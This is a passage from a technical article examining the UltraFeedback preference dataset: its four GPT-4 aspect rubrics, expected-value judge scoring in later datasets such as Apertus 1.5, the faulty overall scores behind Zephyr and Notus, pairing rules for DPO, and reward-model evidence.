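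This is weaker support for the aspect scores than it may seem. Only 100 of the 400 pairs came from UltraFeedback. The other 300 came from AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, test sets that Cui and colleagues used to compare finished models. More importantly, the annotators judged each answer as a whole, and no one checked whether GPT-4's scores for truthfulness or honesty matched human judgements of those aspects.

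GPT-4 and human judges gave the model that Cui and colleagues had trained similar overall win rates, but this average hid opposite differences on two test sets that largely cancelled out. On 266 pairs where the human votes produced a majority, the model won 67.3% of comparisons according to GPT-4 and 64.3% according to people. On the UltraChat questions, GPT-4 gave it a win rate of 61.0% and people gave it 46.3%, while on Evol-Instruct the figures were 57.1% and 68.1%.

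GPT-4 was least reliable on reasoning tasks such as coding, maths and logic, where it gave the model fewer ties and more losses than people did. Cui and colleagues asked an expert to work out the correct answers, and the results closely matched the human verdicts, so for these prompts at least, the disagreement was mostly GPT-4's mistake rather than a difference in taste. If GPT-4 cannot tell whether a proof or program is correct, its truthfulness scores for that answer will also be unreliable.

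### Later versions of the scoring call

Later projects kept the four aspects but changed most other parts of the method. Zamaraeva and colleagues report that the preference data for Tülu 3 has about 270,000 pairs, with answers from 24 models and GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 as the judge.

Melikidze and colleagues expanded the pool to 30 models from 12 families, all with downloadable weights. They still chose a principle at random for each answer, from helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. Rating 30 answers on four aspects takes 120 scores per prompt, and their method is meant to avoid most of that scoring. A reward model predicts the quality of every answer and how uncertain each prediction is, and a selection rule then picks two answers for the judge.

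A fully scored version of their data has 60,829 prompts with 30 answers each, according to Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*. The open-weight model Qwen3-235B rated every answer on all four aspects, producing about 7.3 million aspect scores.

Xu and colleagues describe the training of Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models released in 2026 by Swiss research institutions. They used the same rubric prompts and judge as Melikidze and colleagues, and collected answers from 24 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters. Each request gives the judge one answer to rate on one aspect, and the judge can reply only with a single digit from 1 to 5.

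The digit itself is not the score. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. Xu and colleagues take the probabilities of the five digits, rescale them so that they add up to 1, and calculate the expected value:

aspect score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

Suppose the judge rates two answers for truthfulness and assigns these probabilities:

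| Digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Answer B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The most likely digit is 4 for both answers, so using only that digit would produce a tie. The expected value for answer A is 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.45 + 2.00 + 1.50 = 4.04. For answer B it is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.75 + 1.80 + 0.75 = 3.55. The judge assigns more probability to high scores for A and to low scores for B, and the expected value preserves that difference. Xu and colleagues then average the four expected values to get the mean aspect score.

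If the judge repeatedly drew a digit from these probabilities, the average would approach the expected value. Computing the expected value from one call therefore removes random variation in the digit, as averaging many ratings would, but neither method can correct a misjudgement. The expected value of a single score also breaks nearly all ties, which weakens the case for using aspect scores to avoid them.

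Unlike in the original method, the judge in the Apertus version doesn't see the answers side by side or give reasons for its scores. Because it must reply with one digit, it can't work through a calculation, which probably hurts most on the reasoning tasks where GPT-4 already struggled. But the order of the answers can no longer affect the scores, and the format almost never fails, with only 251 of about 6.2 million answers left without a usable score. The Apertus version needs many more requests, about 25 million, but each one produces a single token.

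The larger pool did not solve the problem of style. In the Apertus data, the chosen answer is the one with the highest mean aspect score of the 24, and the rejected answer is the one with the lowest. Qwen models wrote about 76% of the chosen answers and 14% of the rejected ones, according to the sum of the per-model shares that Xu and colleagues report. The pool includes Qwen models of many sizes, as Cui and colleagues would have recommended, but taking only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers mostly selects the large ones. A model trained on these pairs could learn to imitate Qwen's style along with its quality. The judge is also a Qwen model, and it wrote 21.6% of the chosen answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out self-preference.

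### Gaps in coverage and a contaminated benchmark

UltraFeedback contains only single-turn exchanges, with one prompt and one answer. Cui and colleagues attribute this to limits on time and budget. A model therefore cannot learn from this data to remember an earlier request, ask a useful question or correct itself after a complaint. When they trained their own reward model, they added human preference data from Anthropic, partly to cover longer conversations.

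The dataset has no safety aspect either. Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety conversations and warn that models trained on the data may still produce toxic or unethical text when users try to provoke it. The release includes harmlessness among the principles for the answering models, as Zamaraeva and colleagues note, but GPT-4 never scored answers for it. An answer that explains how to do something dangerous could earn full marks for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues also suspect that the data has too little maths and code, because their trained model remained behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on both.

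UltraFeedback includes all the questions from TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark, which creates a separate problem for anyone who uses the data to study truthfulness. A model trained on UltraFeedback has seen the test questions, along with GPT-4's preferences between several answers to each. If its TruthfulQA score rises after training, the model may have become more truthful in general, or it may only have learned which answers to these questions are popular misconceptions.

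Cui and colleagues checked for contamination only against the three test sets they used for their chat models. They removed 48 prompts that shared a run of 13 words or word parts with those test sets. They advise other researchers to run the same check against their own benchmarks before using the data. Xu and colleagues did so for Apertus 1.5, whose prompts include about 21,000 from UltraFeedback, and their evaluation suite includes TruthfulQA.

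The contamination does less harm when a study compares two ways of scoring the same answers, because both trained models have seen the same questions. But it can still exaggerate the difference between the two models. If aspect scores label the TruthfulQA pairs more accurately than overall scores do, the model trained on aspect scores will do better on those questions, even if it is no more truthful on others.

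## What the four rubrics ask

Cui and colleagues print the instruction-following rubric in their paper, and Melikidze and colleagues, who took their prompts from UltraFeedback, print all four. Xu and colleagues used nearly the same wording for Apertus 1.5, so flaws in the 2023 rubrics can still affect models trained in 2026.

### Instruction following

This rubric divides an instruction into a goal, which is the outcome the user wants, and restrictions on things like style, format or method. If someone asks for a summary of an article in under 100 words, the summary is the goal and the word limit is a restriction.

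An irrelevant answer gets 1, and an answer that meets every requirement gets 5. An answer gets 3 if it meets the goal but neglects the restrictions, if it does the reverse, or if it attends to both with "slight deviations". An answer with "minor deviations" gets 4, and it is hard to see how a judge could tell slight from minor. The later versions also leave out the definitions of goal and restrictions, although the description of a 3 still relies on both words.

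The vitamin D example suggests that GPT-4 applied the levels loosely. It rated Falcon-40B's answer 3 and UltraLM-13B's answer 5, although the user set no restrictions and both answers seem to meet the goal by naming a time of day.

GPT-4 marked Falcon's answer down for lack of detail, which is not one of the rubric's criteria. It also praised both answers it rated 5 for recommending a health professional, although the user hadn't asked about that and all four answers did it. These would be better reasons for a helpfulness score.

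Exact restrictions cause a different problem, because a judge may not notice when an answer breaks them. Melikidze and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B as a judge with these rubrics on RewardBench 2. On questions with precise instructions, it ranked the right answer first only 36.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had to reply with only a number, so it could not count words or check letters before scoring. The result also reflects the judge's scores on all four aspects, so the instruction-following rubric may explain only part of the low score.

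### Truthfulness

The truthfulness rubric lists three kinds of hallucination:

- **Against the world:** the answer gives the wrong year for the first moon landing.
- **Against the prompt:** the user's notes put a meeting on Tuesday, and the answer puts it on Thursday.
- **Against itself:** the answer lists three costs that add up to £300, then gives the total as £400.

The score depends on how much of the answer these errors affect. An answer gets 1 if it is completely unreliable, 3 if it is truthful overall but contains a partial misunderstanding, and 5 if it has no hallucination.

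The levels in between depend on how much of the answer is false and whether the errors affect its main points. These two measures can conflict. For example, a long answer about a medicine might be accurate except for one dose that is ten times too high. Very little of the text is false, but the error could kill someone, and the rubric doesn't mention harm.

Argilla's *Preference tasks*, the documentation for a freely available reimplementation of the scoring prompts, includes a step that the later one-digit versions lack. For truthfulness and helpfulness, the judge names a type and gives a reason before writing the rating and a second reason, so the first reason can influence the rating. The software keeps only the first type the judge lists, so an answer with two kinds of hallucination appears to have one. It also accepts "N/A" as a rating, which is sensible for a poem, whereas the judges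 of Melikidze and Xu must choose a number from 1 to 5.

### Honesty

The honesty rubric compares how confident an answer sounds with how correct it is. Signs of doubt include words such as "probably", a refusal to answer, and a stated confidence level. If an answer contains none of these, the judge should treat it as confident. The five levels amount to this grid:

| The answer is | Confident | Doubtful |
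|---|---|---|
| entirely wrong | 1 | 2 |
| wrong in major ways | 2 | 3 |
| wrong in minor ways | 3 | 4, or 5 if it identifies exactly what may be wrong |
| correct | 5 | 4 |

An answer that declines or says "I don't know" gets 3, the same as a confident answer with minor errors.

Expressing doubt therefore adds at least one point to a wrong answer and takes one from a correct answer. Suppose a model has an answer in mind that is either entirely right, with probability p, or entirely wrong. Its expected honesty scores are:

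confident answer: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

doubtful answer: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

"I don't know": 3

All three expected scores equal 3 when p is 0.5. The confident answer scores highest on average when p is above 0.5, and declining does when p is below it. Expressing doubt is never the best choice. A model that is 60% sure can expect 3.4 for sounding certain and 3.2 for admitting doubt, so the rubric gives it a small incentive to overstate its confidence. This is strange for a rubric meant to reward calibration, although the incentive disappears for partly wrong answers if the model can say where the weak point is.

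The UltraFeedback honesty rubric gives "I don't know" only a 3, whether the model lacks the answer or is withholding it. This has a practical justification, since a model could otherwise get a perfect 5 by never answering anything. But the rule departs from the usual meaning of honesty. *Alignment for Honesty* (2024) defines an honest model as one that answers what it knows and admits what it doesn't, so "I don't know" is completely honest when it is true.

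Truthfulness and honesty are easy to confuse, and the appendix by Melikidze and colleagues swaps the names of the example principles for the answering models. It puts the text about admitting uncertainty under truthfulness and the text about never making up facts under honesty, the reverse of the original paper. The scoring rubrics have the right names. If the same swap exists in the data, it shouldn't affect the scores, but it would mislead anyone who compared answers by principle.

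### Helpfulness

The helpfulness rubric covers correctness and informativeness, with correctness taking priority. An answer with significant errors gets a 1, and one with errors that may cause confusion gets a 2, however much useful information either contains. A correct answer that meets the task's requirements gets a 3. A correct answer needs extensive information to get a 4, and depth and "profound insights" to get a 5.

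Under this rubric, the judge should also consider whether the answer is concise and free of repetition. But none of the five levels mentions length, and the top two reward answers for being extensive or comprehensive. A judge that follows the levels closely will tend to prefer longer answers, even if it has no bias toward length itself. The ideal reply to a simple question may be one sentence, which would get only a 3.

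### One question and four answers

Suppose a user asks, "What is the capital of Australia?" The correct answer is Canberra, but many people think it is Sydney. The writer assigned the scores below based on their own reading of the rubrics, without using a judge model.

| Answer | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is Canberra." | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
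| "It is Sydney." | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "I'm not sure, but it's probably Sydney." | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.25 |
| "I don't know." | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2.75 |

The truthfulness rubric rates whether an answer's claims are true, while the honesty rubric rates whether the answer expresses the right amount of confidence in them. Both Sydney answers make the same false claim, so they get the same truthfulness score, but the one that expresses doubt scores a point higher on honesty. "I don't know" makes no false claim, so it gets full marks for truthfulness, but it gets only a 3 for honesty.

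Some of these scores are debatable. Both Sydney answers name a city, as the user asked, but a judge could decide that a wrong city fails the goal and give them 1 for instruction following. The helpfulness rubric has no level for an answer that is neither wrong nor informative, so the 2 for "I don't know" is a guess. With these scores, "I don't know" rates only half a point higher than the doubtful wrong answer, and a judge slightly more generous to the doubtful answer could reverse the order.

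### Overlap between the rubrics

Three of the four rubrics depend on correctness, so one mistake can lower three scores. For example, the earlier answer about red wine on a carpet made a false claim about bleach. If the judge considers the error minor but confusing, the answer might get 4 for truthfulness, 3 for honesty and 2 for helpfulness.

Honesty and truthfulness overlap especially heavily. An answer that expresses no doubt counts as confident, so its honesty score depends only on its correctness, which is close to what truthfulness measures. The two aspects differ mainly for answers that hedge or decline.

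Helpfulness overlaps with the other three aspects. Under its rubric, the judge should emphasise "Overall Quality", and an answer must meet the task's requirements to score a 3, the same standard as for a 5 in instruction following. Argilla's software offers an extra overall rating, though the helpfulness rating is already close to one. Truthfulness also overlaps with instruction following, because the truthfulness rubric includes contradicting the prompt as one of three kinds of hallucination.

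Correctness influences three of the four aspect scores, and so three-quarters of their mean. The scores would therefore show some correlation even if the judge had no halo effect. A developer may be happy with that weighting, since a wrong answer is usually a bad one.

### Scoring honesty without knowing the answer

The honesty rubric mentions "ground truth", but the prompts that Melikidze and Xu use contain only the user's request and the answer, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge.

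If the judge also treats Sydney as the capital, it will give "It is Sydney" scores of 5, 5, 5 and 3, and "It is Canberra" scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1. This reverses the two means, so the false answer wins by 4.5 to 2.

Recognising its own uncertainty doesn't help the judge much either. Suppose it assigns an answer a 50% chance of being right. By the formulas above, the expected honesty score is 3 whether the answer sounds confident, sounds doubtful or is a refusal, so the score doesn't measure honesty.

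How often this happens depends on the judge and the subject. In the RewardBench 2 test, Qwen3-235B ranked the right answer first on 85.1% of factual questions and 68.9% of maths questions without seeing a reference answer. A strong judge can therefore give useful scores in many cases, but it makes enough errors to matter in a large dataset. These errors are probably concentrated in hard questions, where expressing doubt is most justified.

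A reference answer makes the judge's task much easier. If the prompt includes "Canberra" as the reference, even a weak judge can mark "Sydney" wrong, and then only has to assess the tone. Reference answers, such as those in TruthfulQA and FLAN, work best for questions with short, settled answers. They are less useful for advice or analysis, where a good answer may look nothing like the reference.

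Even with a perfect reference, the rubric can't detect whether a model's stated confidence matches its actual confidence. A lucky guess stated with certainty gets a 5. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compared the uncertainty models express with the uncertainty they actually have, and found that models largely fail to match the two. Testing this requires information about the model, such as whether it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, which a judge reading one answer doesn't have.

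### How consistently a judge applies a rubric

A judge also has to apply a rubric in the same way each time. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, measure this with a method from educational testing. Exam designers use item response theory to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi and colleagues use it to separate the quality of an answer from the way a judge gives out scores:

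P(score is k or higher) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the quality of the answer, and βₖ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of scoring at least k. The parameter α measures how sharply the judge separates answers above and below that threshold.

Suppose the thresholds for a 4 and a 5 are 0.5 and 1.5, and an answer has a quality of 1. If α is 2, the answer has a 73% chance of getting at least 4 and a 27% chance of getting 5, so it gets exactly 4 about 46% of the time. If a more detailed rubric raised α to 4, that figure would rise to 76%. Developers describe every score in the hope of making ratings more consistent in this way, but vague levels such as "slight" and "minor" deviations probably reduce the benefit.

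Exact agreement also depends on the number of points on the scale. If α stays at 2 but the thresholds are half as far apart, an answer midway between them gets the same score just 24% of the time. A 7-point scale can therefore look less consistent than a 3-point scale even when the judge distinguishes answers equally well, because there are more neighbouring scores to choose from, so exact agreement is a poor way to compare scales of different lengths.

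Choi and colleagues apply their method to seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rating tasks use scales of 2 to 11 points. One task, HelpSteer2, rates answers on several 5-point scales, as UltraFeedback does. Each judge scores the same material with the original prompt and three altered versions, which contain typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms.

Choi and colleagues compare a judge with people only after it passes two checks, because agreement with human scores means little if a typing error can change the result. The first check measures how much quality varies among answers with the same score. This spread should be similar for all four prompts, with a standard deviation across them below 10% of its average. The second requires at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality to come from real differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

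They treat a rubric with larger changes, such as reordered items, as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. By that standard, a consistency result for the original instruction-following rubric would not automatically apply to the later versions, which lack the definitions of goal and restrictions.

Choi and colleagues also warn that judges use different parts of the scale. If one judge gives every score from 1 to 5 and another gives only 3, 4 and 5, a 4 from the first can mean something different from a 4 from the second. The UltraFeedback rubrics now have a related problem at the top of the scale. When Melikidze and colleagues drew answers at random from their 30 models, the average score was 4.04, and the recent large models consistently scored close to 5. If two answers both contain no hallucinations and meet every requirement, they both get the top score for truthfulness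 and instruction following, even if one is better.

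## From four scores to one preference label

DPO and the standard reward-model loss need one chosen answer and one rejected answer, so a developer has to combine each answer's four scores into a single number and then decide which two answers to compare. Most developers take a plain average. Melikidze and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) all do this. After the developer uses the averages to pick a pair, training does not use the separate scores.

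### Ways to combine the scores

Take two answers, A and B, with scores in the order instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness. A gets 5, 3, 3 and 5. It does what the user asked and gives plenty of detail, but some of the detail is wrong. B gets 4, 5, 5 and 3, because it is accurate but thin. (A strict judge would not give A a 5 for helpfulness, since that rubric requires accuracy, but a judge that scores each aspect in a separate request can easily be inconsistent.)

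| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain mean | 4.0 | 4.25 | B |
| instruction following and helpfulness count double | 4.33 | 4.0 | A |
| mean without honesty | 4.33 | 4.0 | A |
| lowest score | 3 | 3 | tie |
| truthfulness first | 3 | 5 | B |

If instruction following and helpfulness each have weight w and the other two aspects each have weight 1, A's weighted total is 10w + 6 and B's is 7w + 10. A wins whenever w is above 1.33.

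Weighting the four scores equally is also a choice. Truthfulness and honesty both depend heavily on correctness, so a plain mean counts much of it twice. A developer who treats them as one quality might drop the honesty score, and that can reverse the preference label even though the judge's scores haven't changed.

Ranking answers by their lowest score prevents high scores from hiding a serious fault, such as a 1 for truthfulness. But a single mistaken rating can give a good answer a low rank. Ties also become common again because whole-number ratings allow only five possible results.

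*E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) uses a related rule to decide whether an answer counts as correct. For Evol-Instruct prompts, helpfulness and instruction following must both be at least 4. For TruthfulQA prompts, honesty and truthfulness must both be 5. A would pass the Evol-Instruct test and fail the TruthfulQA test, and B would do the reverse. Unlike a fixed average, these thresholds depend on what each kind of prompt is for.

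If truthfulness comes first, the other scores only break ties. This could suit medical questions, but it rewards saying very little. "I don't know" gets 5 for truthfulness, so it would beat a full and useful answer with one trivial slip. The rule also works badly with the expected scores in the Apertus data, which almost never tie exactly. A lead of 0.01 in truthfulness would decide the label, and the other three scores would hardly ever count. Requiring a minimum truthfulness score and averaging the rest would be more sensible.

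The weights can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts separate scores for qualities such as honesty, verbosity and safety. A small network then sets the weight of each score based on the prompt, so truthfulness could count for more in a question about drug doses than in a request for a poem. Because the developer doesn't set these weights directly, they have to check that the network has learned reasonable ones.

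Software from Argilla, a data-annotation company, also includes an overall rating, which is meant to replace the average of the four aspect scores and saves three requests per prompt. But the judge model then has to combine the aspects itself, and Li and colleagues found that models usually do this worse than a calculator.

### The faulty overall scores

Developers using UltraFeedback don't have to combine the four scores, because the dataset also includes an overall score that GPT-4 gave in response to the critique prompt. The chat model Zephyr-7B was trained on labels based on that overall score, though its developers' paper apparently doesn't make this clear.

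In *Zephyr* (2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, on about 200,000 example conversations, then applied DPO to pairs from UltraFeedback. According to their paper, the chosen answer in each pair had the "highest mean score", which sounds like the mean of the aspect scores. But Argilla examined the data and found that the ranking used the overall score. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) also describes the chosen answer in the binarised dataset as the one with the highest overall score.

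Argilla found a fault in these scores by sorting the pairs by the chosen answer's rating and reading the ones at the top. Some of the answers were bad and had highly negative critiques from GPT-4, yet their overall scores were very high, usually a perfect 10.

A false 10 is about the most harmful error here because no other answer can score higher. The bad answer becomes the chosen one unless another answer also has a 10. DPO then makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer GPT-4 had just criticised.

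Argilla found hundreds of these cases and later narrowed its search to about 2,000 suspect ones. It reported the bug to the UltraFeedback developers and told the Hugging Face team behind Zephyr. While work on a fix continued, Argilla switched to the mean aspect score. It reports that the Hugging Face team ran its own experiment to validate the change.

The switch changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts. The faulty scores can explain only a small part of this, because the 2,000 suspect cases could affect at most about 3% of the 63,967 prompts. Most of the changes must come from real differences between the two kinds of score, or from ties that the two methods broke differently.

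Two rules that each picked one of four answers at random would disagree 75% of the time, so a 50% disagreement rate is only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Both scores came from GPT-4 and covered the same four qualities, so GPT-4's choice of best answer depended heavily on how the developers asked for the scores.

#### Notus against Zephyr

Argilla trained Notus-7B on the new pairs, starting from the same SFT model as Zephyr and using the same recipe, so only the preference data differed.

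| Measure | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| score behind the labels | overall score | mean aspect score |
| AlpacaEval (win rate against an older OpenAI model) | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| MT-Bench (GPT-4's rating out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| average of seven academic benchmarks | 52.15 | 52.89 |
| TruthfulQA, one of the seven | 57.45 | 54.37 |

Argilla says that Notus outperforms Zephyr on AlpacaEval, but the difference is only 0.82 points. Tunstall and colleagues report a standard error of 1.03 points for Zephyr's result alone, so chance could easily produce a gap this size. The two models also score almost the same on MT-Bench.

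Notus did better on five of the seven academic benchmarks. Its largest gains were 2.6 points on ARC (science questions) and 2.4 points on GSM8K (school maths problems). It did 3.1 points worse on TruthfulQA, although truthfulness and honesty make up half of the mean aspect score. We can conclude little from that drop, because UltraFeedback contains the TruthfulQA questions. Argilla warns that the TruthfulQA results are probably inaccurate for both models.

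Even a clear win for Notus would not have shown that aspect scores are better, because switching to them also removed the faulty 10s and replaced ratings of single answers with ratings GPT-4 gave while comparing four answers side by side. Argilla left open which kind of score would work better once the overall scores were repaired. Cui and colleagues had trained one version of their reward model, UltraRM, on the aspect scores alone, and Ivison and colleagues later compared the two kinds of score in language-model training.

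More surprisingly, two datasets whose chosen answers differed for half of the prompts produced models of about the same quality. Perhaps the two chosen answers were often about equally good. DPO may also tolerate a fair number of doubtful labels, as long as the chosen answer is better in most pairs.

### Which values a label encodes

If the weights can decide the winner, a preference label reflects a judgement about which qualities matter most. *Helpful or Safe?*, a study from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested whether UltraFeedback's binarised labels reflect a general notion of quality or one particular set of values. It scored both answers in 500 random pairs with three other scorers and measured how often each scorer favoured the chosen answer.

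| Scorer | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general reward model trained without UltraFeedback | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM with its usual weights | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM's safety score alone | 45.2% |

According to the study, the results are consistent with a specific trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The general reward models mostly reproduce the labels, but the safety score does not.

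The safety result is only weak evidence that the labels favour unsafe answers. With 500 pairs, 45.2% is just over two standard errors below the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.033). Labels that consistently favoured unsafe answers would produce a much lower figure. Many UltraFeedback prompts, such as the one about vitamin D, involve little conflict between helpfulness and safety, so there is little for a safety score to measure. The labels may be mostly unrelated to safety.

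There is also some doubt about what the safety score measures. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the 19 named scores that ArmoRM produces and warns that a score's name does not establish whether anyone can audit the score. The workshop study's safety scorer was at least trained on a dedicated safety dataset.

*Helpful or Safe?* attributes the value choice to the step that turns four scores into one verdict. That is true of A and B, where different weights reverse the label. But it cannot fully explain the safety result, because GPT-4 never scored the answers for safety, and no weighting of the four aspects it did score can make up for that. Cui and colleagues made that value choice earlier, when they left safety out of the aspects to be scored.

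The general reward models also disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, found a similar result with another reward model, which agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels in UltraFeedback and three other general datasets. They suggest that some of these choices were arbitrary or between nearly identical answers. The reward model may also be wrong, so the disagreement doesn't measure how many labels are mistaken.

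Djuhera and colleagues used the reward model's scores to help build a cleaner dataset, UltraMix. It is 30% smaller than the best of the five datasets they studied, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. They also filtered by prompt quality and type of task, and found that neither prompt quality nor the reward model's scores were enough on their own. The reward model's scores matched the labels more often in the fifth dataset, which contains only code. They think this may be because faults such as syntax errors and missing features are easier to spot. A label is more dependable when one answer is clearly worse, and that depends partly on how the developer picks the pair.

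### Which answers to compare

Each Zephyr pair consisted of the best of four answers and one of the other three, picked at random. Tunstall and colleagues considered using the worst answer instead, but chose a random one to make the data more diverse and DPO's task harder.

This rule produces a gap only slightly wider than picking two answers at random. If scores are spread evenly between 1 and 5, the average gaps are:

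| Pair | Average gap |
|---|---|
| two random answers | 1.33 |
| best of four and a random other | 1.60 |
| best and worst of four | 2.40 |
| best and worst of 30 | 3.74 |

Real scores are less evenly spread, and many modern models score close to 5, so random pairs are often closer than this.

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine pairing rules on the UltraFeedback prompts, with 30 answers available for each prompt. For most rules, a judge rated the answers on the four aspects, and the answer in each pair with the higher mean score became the chosen one. They used each set of pairs to train the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

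The table shows how many points seven of the rules added. The DPO column gives the average gain over four benchmarks, on which the SFT model averaged 50.6. The reward-model column gives the gain on RewardBench 2, where the starting score was 29.0.

| Pairing rule | Answers judged per prompt | DPO model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| two random answers | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| best of four and a random other | 4 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
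| best and worst of 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| two answers predicted to be good (DTS) | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| one predicted good, one predicted bad (DRTS) | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| largest possible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| large Qwen model and small Qwen model (DeltaQwen) | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as meaningful if it is at least 0.8 points for the DPO model or 2 points for the reward model. By that standard, the original UltraFeedback rule did slightly worse than random pairs in DPO training and no better in reward-model training, even though it needed twice as many judgements. Pairing the best answer with the worst roughly tripled the original rule's gain in DPO training, which is evidence against the decision to make DPO's task harder.

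#### Active selection

Active selection uses a reward model's predictions to choose which two of the 30 answers to judge. Melikidze and colleagues make these predictions with a group of small networks. The average of the networks' predictions is the expected reward, and the spread between them measures how uncertain that estimate is.

DRTS draws one plausible reward for each answer from these predictions and picks the answer with the highest. It then draws again for each answer and picks the one with the lowest. The random draws add variety because an answer with an uncertain reward will sometimes get the highest or lowest draw.

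DeltaUCB picks the two answers whose rewards could differ the most. Say the predicted rewards are 4 ± 0.2 for answer X, 2 ± 0.2 for Y and 2.5 ± 1.5 for Z. X's reward could be as high as 4.2, while Y's could be as low as 1.8 and Z's as low as 1.0. DeltaUCB sends X and Z to the judge, because their gap could reach 3.2, compared with 2.4 for X and Y. If Z turns out to be a good answer, the reward model learns from the error and predicts rewards better for later prompts.

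With either method, DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better models than DPO on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the original UltraFeedback rule. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original dataset. Both methods reduce only the amount of judging, because all 30 models still have to write an answer to every prompt. In these experiments, Melikidze and colleagues judged every answer in advance anyway so that they could compare the rules.

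DTS, an older method for finding two good answers, did worse than random selection in both kinds of training. The quality of the chosen answer seems to matter less than how much better it is than the rejected one. When both answers are strong, the label provides little information about what to improve, and a small error by the judge can reverse it.

#### Pairs without a judge

DeltaQwen always labels the answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. It produced the highest average in DPO training without using any aspect scores. This weakens the case for aspect scores, since the developer only needed to know that one model was much stronger than the other.

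Much of DeltaQwen's gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 8.3 points for DRTS, 7.7 for DeltaQwen, 6.7 for DeltaUCB and 5.2 for the best and worst of 30. DeltaQwen also produced by far the worst reward model, and its advantage disappeared when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related training methods. They blame the lack of variety in pairs that always come from the same two models. A judge therefore still seems useful for making pairs that work with different kinds of training, but these results don't show that it needs to score four aspects.

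### When the gap is very wide

For the Apertus 1.5 data, Xu and colleagues paired the best of 24 answers to each prompt with the worst. Of the chosen answers, 86.5% scored at least 4.9 out of 5. Of the rejected ones, 96.7% scored below 2, the lowest band, and most scored almost exactly 1. The average gap was 3.77 points out of a possible 4.

With gaps like these, choosing a mean, a weighted mean or a minimum makes little difference to the label. An answer with a mean of at least 4.9 must score at least 4.6 on every aspect, because its four scores add up to at least 19.6 and none can exceed 5. In 95% of pairs, the rejected answer had a mean of 1.74 or less, so none of its aspect scores could exceed 3.96. Both conditions must hold in at least 81% of pairs. In those pairs, the chosen answer wins on every aspect, so every rule in the table for A and B would produce the same label.

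The wide gap also limits what the model can learn about each aspect. If the rejected answer is false, unhelpful and off topic, the label doesn't show which fault matters. Three small models wrote 73% of the rejected answers, so a model trained on these pairs may partly learn to avoid those models' style. The label can also be wrong despite a wide gap, because a judge that has learned a common misconception can give the false answer the higher score.

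Aspect scores could still help choose among the best answers. When several of the 24 answers have means close to 5, tiny differences in the judge's probabilities decide which one becomes the chosen answer. A developer could instead require near-perfect truthfulness and then take the most helpful of the remaining answers. This would not reverse the preference label, but it would change the example the model learns from.

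The scores could also help developers find pairs that differ mainly in one quality. To teach truthfulness, for example, a developer could look for two answers that score similarly on instruction following and helpfulness but very differently on truthfulness. These pairs would have a smaller overall gap, so the judge's errors would matter more. They would also be rare if the four scores usually rise and fall together.

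Xu and colleagues instead had the judge score only helpfulness in their online DPO stage, where the model in training writes several answers to each prompt. They did so because they had found the four aspect scores to be strongly correlated. But answers from one model are likely to be closer in quality than answers from 24 different ones, so trade-offs like the one between A and B should be more common at this stage.

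## Evidence from reward models

Reward models give a fairly direct test of preference labels, because researchers can compare the models' choices with people's without first training a chatbot. Cui and colleagues used their own reward model, UltraRM, to compare UltraFeedback's two kinds of score. The mean aspect score did slightly better, but the two kinds of score differed in too many ways to attribute the gain to rating aspects separately. Later researchers built reward models that predict each aspect separately. When they compared models trained on matched data, predicting aspects separately did not improve accuracy.

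### UltraRM

UltraRM starts from Llama 2 13B. Cui and colleagues trained it on 749,702 preference pairs, less than half of them from UltraFeedback.

| Source | Pairs |
|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 |
| Stanford SHP (community votes on answers to online posts) | 198,556 |
| Anthropic Helpful (conversations with an assistant) | 118,263 |
| OpenAI Summarization | 92,858 |

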